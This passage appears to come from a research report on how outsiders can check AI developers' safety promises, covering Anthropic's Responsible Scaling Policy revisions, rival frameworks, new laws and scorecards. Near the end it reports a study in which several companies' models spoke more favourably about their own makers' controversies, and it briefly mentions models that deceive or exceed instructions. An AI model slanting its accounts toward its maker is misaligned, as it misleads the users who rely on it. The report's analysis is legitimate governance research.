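Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made the White House commitments. The reporting clause covered only models more powerful overall than any then available. A company could release a weaker model without a report and not break its commitment, so anyone checking compliance has to determine which models the clause covered.

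Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on testing its models for dangerous abilities and on what it will do if it finds them. Anyone could check whether a company had published one by the deadline. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This promise is harder to check because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. An outsider could check it only if the company had published a measurable threshold, such as a score on a named test.

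The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six countries and ten companies among the signers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. The list of signers is slightly uncertain, because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan.

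The French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. Observers can confirm that the repository has opened, but without a deadline they can hardly show that anyone broke the promise to open it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement contained what was needed but would never work without regulators to follow up.

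### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. One set of safeguards, ASL-3, was meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make biological weapons, and to stop criminal groups from stealing the model.

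Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also monitor the abilities of any new model during training. If the new model was at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

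Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower its requirements, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

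Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations.

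| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What if the required safeguards are not ready? | Use interim measures, restrict the model or pause training | No general duty to pause |
| What if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals? | No separate rule | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| What if every leading rival has strong safeguards? | No separate rule | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
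| What if a rival goes ahead without safeguards? | May lower its own, after admitting the danger | May go ahead, but must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |
| What must it publish? | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

The two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 average pace, into one. They also depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Outsiders would find it hard to show that the company should have delayed. The new publishing duties are much easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appears within six months. In the terms Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties, Anthropic replaced a deep commitment with shallower ones. A better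 record of compliance after February 2026 would therefore not show that the company had become more careful.

### Reasons, defence and criticism

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that the original plan had partly worked. The policy had pushed the company to build ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic said the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies had not settled the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

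Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. The underlying argument is that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

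Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Futurism, which reported his remarks, was sceptical, noting that the new policy appeared on the day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it loosened its limits on military use. But that dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the policy does not cover, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the policy, said it had been in preparation for about a year.

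Karnofsky defended the revision as correcting a design mistake. In his view, the ASL-3 rules had worked because they set an ambitious but achievable goal. The next level would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers within about two years, which he thought impossible without a pause that might last for years. He expected that if Anthropic stopped alone, on evidence that did not persuade others, it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also said he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

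Most revealingly, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude from the company's own test results that models were still below the next threshold, because staff knew that declaring a model over it could force a pause. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, readers should be more cautious about assessments written under the old policy, and a company that no longer has to stop may describe its risks more frankly, though it also has less reason to act on them.

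In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that a company that will not keep a promise should admit it early, but he thought Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and made later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He also denied that the old exception already covered the change, because it described an emergency in which a rival went first, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to cross a threshold before anyone else. He described what remained as "no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes too far, because Anthropic still commits to publish reports and, in limited cases, to delay, but it fairly describes most of the safeguards for more dangerous models.

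Anthropic has a good defence if only the written policy counts, because it had always kept the right to revise the policy and did so openly. But some of its staff had apparently promised more. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI risk, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Conversations like these are hard to check later, though they may shape people's expectations more than the policy itself does.

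The research organisation GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody would follow. It valued the new reports but noted that they still relied largely on what the company said about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What rivals' frameworks allow

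Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself room to loosen its commitments. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly, which outsiders could at least look for.

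Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not name an event that would release the company from its commitments, and it did not promise an announcement.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, included the exception in its definition of danger. It set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offered the same help, a new Meta model might not count as dangerous enough to hold back, and Meta would not have to invoke an exception.

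### What outsiders can see

Researchers studying Hungary could trace appointments, court cases and state advertising. AI developers leave fewer public traces, and they control most of them.

| Record | Nearest state counterpart | Who decides what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and Risk Reports | None | The developer |
| Archived versions of policies | Official gazette | The developer |
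| Outside evaluations | Audit | The evaluator, within the access the developer grants |
| Incident reports | Accident register | The developer, under rules set by law |
| Securities filings | Budget and public accounts | The developer, under securities law |
| Evidence from lawsuits | Court record | The parties and the judge |
| Insiders' accounts | None | The insider |

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. It has no close counterpart in government because it combines a product description with the developer's own safety tests. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several models at once, including some used only internally, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Such documents can prove that a company published something, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests they describe.

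**Archived policies.** Anthropic (2026) keeps a page with every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and, for some of them, a copy with the changes marked. This is the closest equivalent to a government gazette, which records the official text of a law on a given date. The policy changed again in April and May 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). One of the April revisions lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct therefore needs the version in force at the time, and it is safer to save a copy because a company can alter its own website.

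The archive also contains lapses that Anthropic itself reported. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities. The next version of its policy extended the limit to six months, so someone who read only that version would think the late tests were on time.

**Outside evaluations.** Government institutes and independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models, also publish findings. They resemble auditors but mostly see what the company agrees to show them, whereas a state audit office usually has a legal right to see documents. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers extremely capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company,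 and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential details.

Anthropic also commits to a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The clause includes no promise to publish the result, and the review does not cover whether the procedures made the models safer. A company could pass such a review and still show the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

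**Financial filings and lawsuits.** Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long filed reports with the US securities regulator. Anthropic joined them when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its first annual report as a listed company is not due until 2027. A listed company must publish audited accounts, disclose major risks to its business and report certain important events promptly. Investors can sue if it misleads them about something material. These filings are much less useful than a government budget for checking safety promises, because a company can report one figure for all its research without saying how much it spent on safety. Lawsuits can reveal more, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did when it put internal emails and sworn testimony on the public record, but they cover only the matters in dispute.

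Some state records have no equivalent at AI companies. No developer has to publish how its board voted on releasing a model, how much computing power its safety teams received or which staff objected, so insiders are often the only source. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary. If a report proves true and involves a serious safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public.

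The accounts that reach outsiders are not a fair sample, because people who go public may have a grievance and others may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs. Karnofsky, for example, described the pressure over test results while defending a new policy he had helped to write.

### What the law now requires

Three sets of rules turn some of these promises into legal duties, although one of them is not yet in force.

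| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must publish | What goes to officials | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
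| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Technical documents and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The duty to follow it matters most, because a company that breaks the promises in its framework now also breaks the law. Developers must usually report a serious incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

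SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The company has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. California's attorney general enforces the law, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

A company can still rewrite its framework, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. California therefore enforces the current promise and creates a record of the old one, but a company can still weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient. The legal duty may also apply to a different document from the one people argue about. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would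 not automatically break California law. A false statement in any document about how the company manages catastrophic risk still could.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives companies less time to report an incident than California's law does, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Companies do not have to comply until January 2027.

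The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model in that category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

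Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and to fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. Signers of the code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know that a company broke a promise long before the public does.

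## What checks of AI developers' promises have found

Most checks of AI developers' promises have scored documents that the companies published, so a low score can mean either that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise but didn't publish evidence of it.

### The White House commitments, item by item

The most detailed check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments do not define success, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no items, much as political scientists do with manifestos. The commitment to protect model weights became three items: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats,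 and limits access to staff who need it.

A company passed an item only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. If an item concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship at that date, which for OpenAI was o1. The 480 scores (16 companies times 30 items) therefore describe 2024 and are of little use for judging current models or policies.

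On average, companies passed 53% of the items. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated sound and images, or record their origin | 4 | 92% |
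| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, the average for protecting model weights is 17% and 11 companies score zero, but later in the text the average is 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The text lists it among the companies that scored zero, but in the tables it passes all three items automatically because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Without those three passes, the total is eight out of 48,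 or 17%. With them, it is 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and ten companies score zero. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible, and gives eight out of 45, or 18%.

None of these figures shows how well companies protected their weights. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some disclosure is possible, though, because at least one company publicly satisfied each of the three items. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, mentioned a programme against insider threats.

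### How much the scores can bear

Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so they passed all four watermarking items without doing anything. The other eight averaged about 84%, which would still be the highest score for any commitment. Without the automatic passes and Palantir's three, the overall share of items passed falls from 256 out of 480 (53%) to 221 out of 445 (50%). The drop can be larger for a single company, such as Inflection, a chatbot maker, which falls from 11 out of 30 (37%) to seven out of 26 (27%).

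The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose this rule to treat every company alike, but acknowledged that it made them doubt whether such broad commitments meant much. A promise to protect children is hard to score because it is so broad, like a party's promise to respect families.

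Vague wording also made the scorers disagree. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and gave the same answer for 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by luck. If both scorers had answered yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half of the items:

(0.53 × 0.53) + (0.47 × 0.47) ≈ 0.50

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, compares the agreement above that level with the most that was possible:

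(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues called their agreement substantial, but statisticians usually call a value around 0.5 moderate. The calculation uses the final pass rate as a stand-in for how often each scorer first answered yes. The whole team settled the remaining 117 scores by discussion, so almost a quarter of the results depend on a judgement that another team might have made differently. A gap of one or two items between companies, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore means little, but differences in judgement can't explain the much larger gap between OpenAI's 25 passes and Apple's four.

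Companies tend to judge themselves more generously than the researchers do. Meta counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic at least made its claims easy to check by publishing a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment.

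The scores do not show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This would be the same selection effect seen in treaties. Scores from before July 2023 would have helped separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they were doing anyway.

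### Who published a safety framework

A simpler test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published the safety framework it had promised. Four more companies later joined the original 16. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have published a framework and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. This matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

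The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter. Just after the deadline, it judged that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of the ten an F, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's B−. The ten included Meta, even though it had published a framework earlier that month. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether publishing any framework is enough to keep the promise, or whether the framework must include everything the company agreed to.

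A company can also keep its promise to publish a safety framework by publishing one whose commitments are too vague to test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

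### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert ratings instead of yes-or-no items. Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and information sharing. The evidence was grouped under 37 indicators, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026, and came from company documents, research papers, test results and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

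| Company | Overall grade (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
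| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Most of these grades measure the quality of a company's safety work, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek got an F, but it never signed the Seoul commitments, so the grade is not evidence that it broke them.

In one finding that directly concerns promises, the panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Readers can check this by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' policies. The comparison shows that companies changed their promises before having to act on them, but not that any company released a model that its policy at the time required it to hold back.

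The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral examiner, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Companies earn credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a halt to the development of superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Neither indicator measures how a company handles its models. A panel less worried about AI risk might have given higher grades, though probably in a similar order, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also led Wang and colleagues' scores for 2024. But both rankings favour companies that disclose a lot, so they are not fully independent of each other.

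Small differences between the companies' scores are not meaningful. Z.ai scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. If the six domains count equally, one reviewer raising a company's grade by a full letter in one domain would add 1 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.02 points, to its overall score. The institute keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. V-Dem, by contrast, publishes its experts' individual ratings.

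Changes in grades over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. A company could lose marks on these without having changed its conduct.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy such models and can add the controls they need. It also said that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe for everyone else. The objection has some force for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its models, such as those on monitoring. But more than a year after the deadline, Mistral still had not published a full version of the safety framework it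 promised at Seoul, and the objection does not explain why. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, had no framework either. Meta published one while still releasing open-weight models.

### What companies choose to disclose

All these checks depend on disclosure, so scores can change when companies publish more or less, even if their conduct stays the same. Since 2023, academic researchers have scored developers' transparency on 100 indicators. The ten developers scored in the first year averaged 37 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported improvement in every area and an average of 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average had fallen to 40.

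Part of that 18-point drop comes from a change in what the researchers measured. In 2024 they approached 19 developers and scored the 14 that provided reports, a group likely to be more open than the rest. For 2025 they used new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The drop therefore cannot show how much less open any one company became.

The 2025 results also help explain why a published safety test is limited evidence. Companies generally disclosed that they had evaluated their models' abilities and risks but revealed much less about their methods or the role of outside testers, so readers often could not reproduce the tests. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking near the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

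Self-reports to international bodies have similar limits. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the first reports under a voluntary scheme based on a G7 code of conduct for AI. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations. According to a summary of that analysis in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described matched what happened in the real world.

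That makes means–ends decoupling possible, because an organisation might apply every control in its report without knowing whether any of them reduced harm. The 20 organisations had volunteered, so they may have been better prepared than those that did not take part. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, some used their reports as a diplomatic signal that they supported international norms. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports because they feared it would punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since an organisation that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But without some comparison, outsiders can hardly tell which reports are serious and which are mainly diplomatic gestures.

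### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The promise looked testable because it had a number and a deadline.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

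These accounts are good evidence that the promise did not affect how OpenAI allocated its computing power in the first year. A named leader of the team and several other insiders described the same shortage, and the end of the team is public knowledge. The accounts do not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four years end in July 2027 and the company could have planned to use most of the computing power later or counted similar work by other teams toward the promise.

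The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of all the computing power it would later use. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would owe alignment research 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If its total use later grew to 1,000 units a year, those five units would be 0.5% of the total, while a fifth would be 200 units. Only OpenAI knows how much it had secured in 2023 and what it has since counted as alignment research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met either figure.

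### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, calling it an experimental version of its most intelligent model. It published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and tests) 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller one towards the end of the month.

Google had promised the White House reports on significant new public models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether each model was fit to deploy. Google defended the release by saying that it was experimental, that the model had been tested, and that full documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Critics replied that anyone could already use the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google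 of breaking its Seoul commitments.

No one disputes the dates, so this episode is much easier to check than OpenAI's pledge. For three weeks the public had access to a leading model without the information that was meant to justify its release, though that does not show that Google had skipped the tests. Whether Google broke its promise depends on whether an experimental release counts as a significant public one and on how soon a report must follow, for which the White House text set no deadline.

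Anyone who checked at the end of 2025 whether Google had published a report on the model would have recorded a pass, because a yes-or-no score does not show how late the report was. Researchers who score such promises should therefore record the number of days between release and report, just as they would record how late a government passed a law.

### What a cancelled release would show

A company's decision to cancel a planned release because the model had failed its safety tests would be stronger evidence of institutional change than any published framework. A company that ran its tests only for show would probably release the model anyway.

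Even then, outsiders could not assume that a written promise had forced the company to hold the model back. A model can fail an internal standard without crossing a danger threshold in the company's published framework. The company might also have commercial reasons, since customers would be unlikely to want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.

One cancelled release would also be little evidence of how often failing the tests stops a release. A company that shelved one of two models that failed would be applying its standards much less strictly than a company that shelved its only failure. To calculate the rate, researchers would need a list of every model that failed, including any the company released anyway.

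## Applying the methods where records are missing

AI companies control most of the records that would show whether they kept their safety promises, so some methods developed for studying governments work much less well on these companies than others do.

| Method | What it needs | What outsiders can get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge coding | Specific promises, and evidence on each | The text of the promises, but evidence on only some | A range for the share kept |
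| Gap scores | Rules, and evidence of the matching practice | Good evidence on released models, little on conduct inside the company | How far a model departs from its published rules |
| Expert ratings | Several informed and independent experts per company | A small pool of experts, who mostly read the same public documents | Which companies have stronger published policies, in broad groups |
| Countable indicators | Dated events over many years | Releases, reports and policy changes since 2023 | Whether a company met a dated duty, and how late |
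| Process tracing | Records of how people made a decision | Lawsuits, leaks and insiders' accounts | A firm answer only if a revealing document surfaces |
| Causal comparison | Many similar firms, with and without the commitment | One or two dozen firms over about three years | Very little yet about what a commitment changed |

Researchers have already scored AI companies' pledges, graded their policies and tested their models. The conclusions about process tracing and causal comparison are inferences from what those methods require, not findings from studies of AI companies. The ways of handling unknown and rewritten promises described later in this section also extend existing methods and are not established practice.

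### Few companies and few independent experts

The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so most frameworks are too new to show a trend. There are also too few companies for most statistical comparisons.

A small group can still produce a clear pattern. In the 2024 scores by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places among 16 companies, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. If membership were unrelated to the scores, this would happen by chance once in 8,008 orderings, on average. But it could be another selection effect, since the members included most of the leading model developers among the 16, which may already have had larger safety teams and published more. To rule that out, a researcher would need to compare them with similar developers outside the forum, and there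 were hardly any.

Independent experts who can rate AI companies are also scarce, because people who know the companies well have often worked for them, advised them or tested their models. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' scores for 12 safety frameworks, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

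Raters may also be measuring different things. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and Meta's framework described possible threats in more detail. Other raters also considered research and model reports. Short descriptions of invented companies, like V-Dem's vignettes of invented countries, could show which raters are strict, but not what happens inside a real company.

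Countable indicators take less expertise to check. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although Stelling and colleagues note that the company's framework committed it to sharing test results. Anyone could confirm from the release date that the card was missing. Trends are harder to interpret. If a company reports two serious incidents one year and five the next, its models may have become more dangerous, but it may also have gained users or become better at noticing problems.

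### When investigators see only some of the documents

Process tracing works with a single case, so the small number of companies matters less. But investigators may fail to find evidence that exists. The earlier example of a hoop test assumed they would find the expected evidence if it existed, and failing to find it reduced belief in the claim from 50% to 9%. If they see only one in five of the existing documents, finding nothing reduces belief only to 47%, because they would probably have found nothing even if the claim were true.

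A smoking gun is just as strong as evidence when many records are missing. In the same example, finding one raised belief in the claim to 91%, and it would still do so if investigators saw only a fifth of the documents. Investigators of a closed company should therefore look for documents that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, and conclude little if they don't find one.

These calculations assume that documents supporting the claim are as likely to reach outsiders as any others, but companies have reasons to hide the damaging ones. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) advises researchers to first work out how the people involved decide whether to leave traces. That advice applies even to reviewers a company invites in. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues,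 2025) warns that staff who expect a review might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

### Testing the released model

Outsiders studying an AI company can put the same question to a released model thousands of times under slightly different conditions. Researchers who study states lack this advantage because they cannot make a government repeat a decision.

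*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between companies' published rules for their models and the models' behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 test questions for each rule and had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied. The compliance scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

These scores match each rule with the relevant conduct, as a gap score should, but they are a poor way to rank the companies. Each company's models faced different rules, and Google's rules came from a 2022 research project called Sparrow. The researchers also chose questions likely to produce both good and bad answers, so OpenAI's score does not mean that 76% of its model's everyday answers followed the rules. The models are also old now.

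Badly worded rules can distort the results. One OpenAI rule limited models to generic safety advice in dangerous situations, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though those answers could have saved a life. A reader who saw only the low score might have concluded that the models did not try to prevent harm.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect the reputations of the companies that made them. They registered their plan in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to be more favourable about their own makers' controversies than about other companies'. For xAI, the effect was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism. They found no such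 evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

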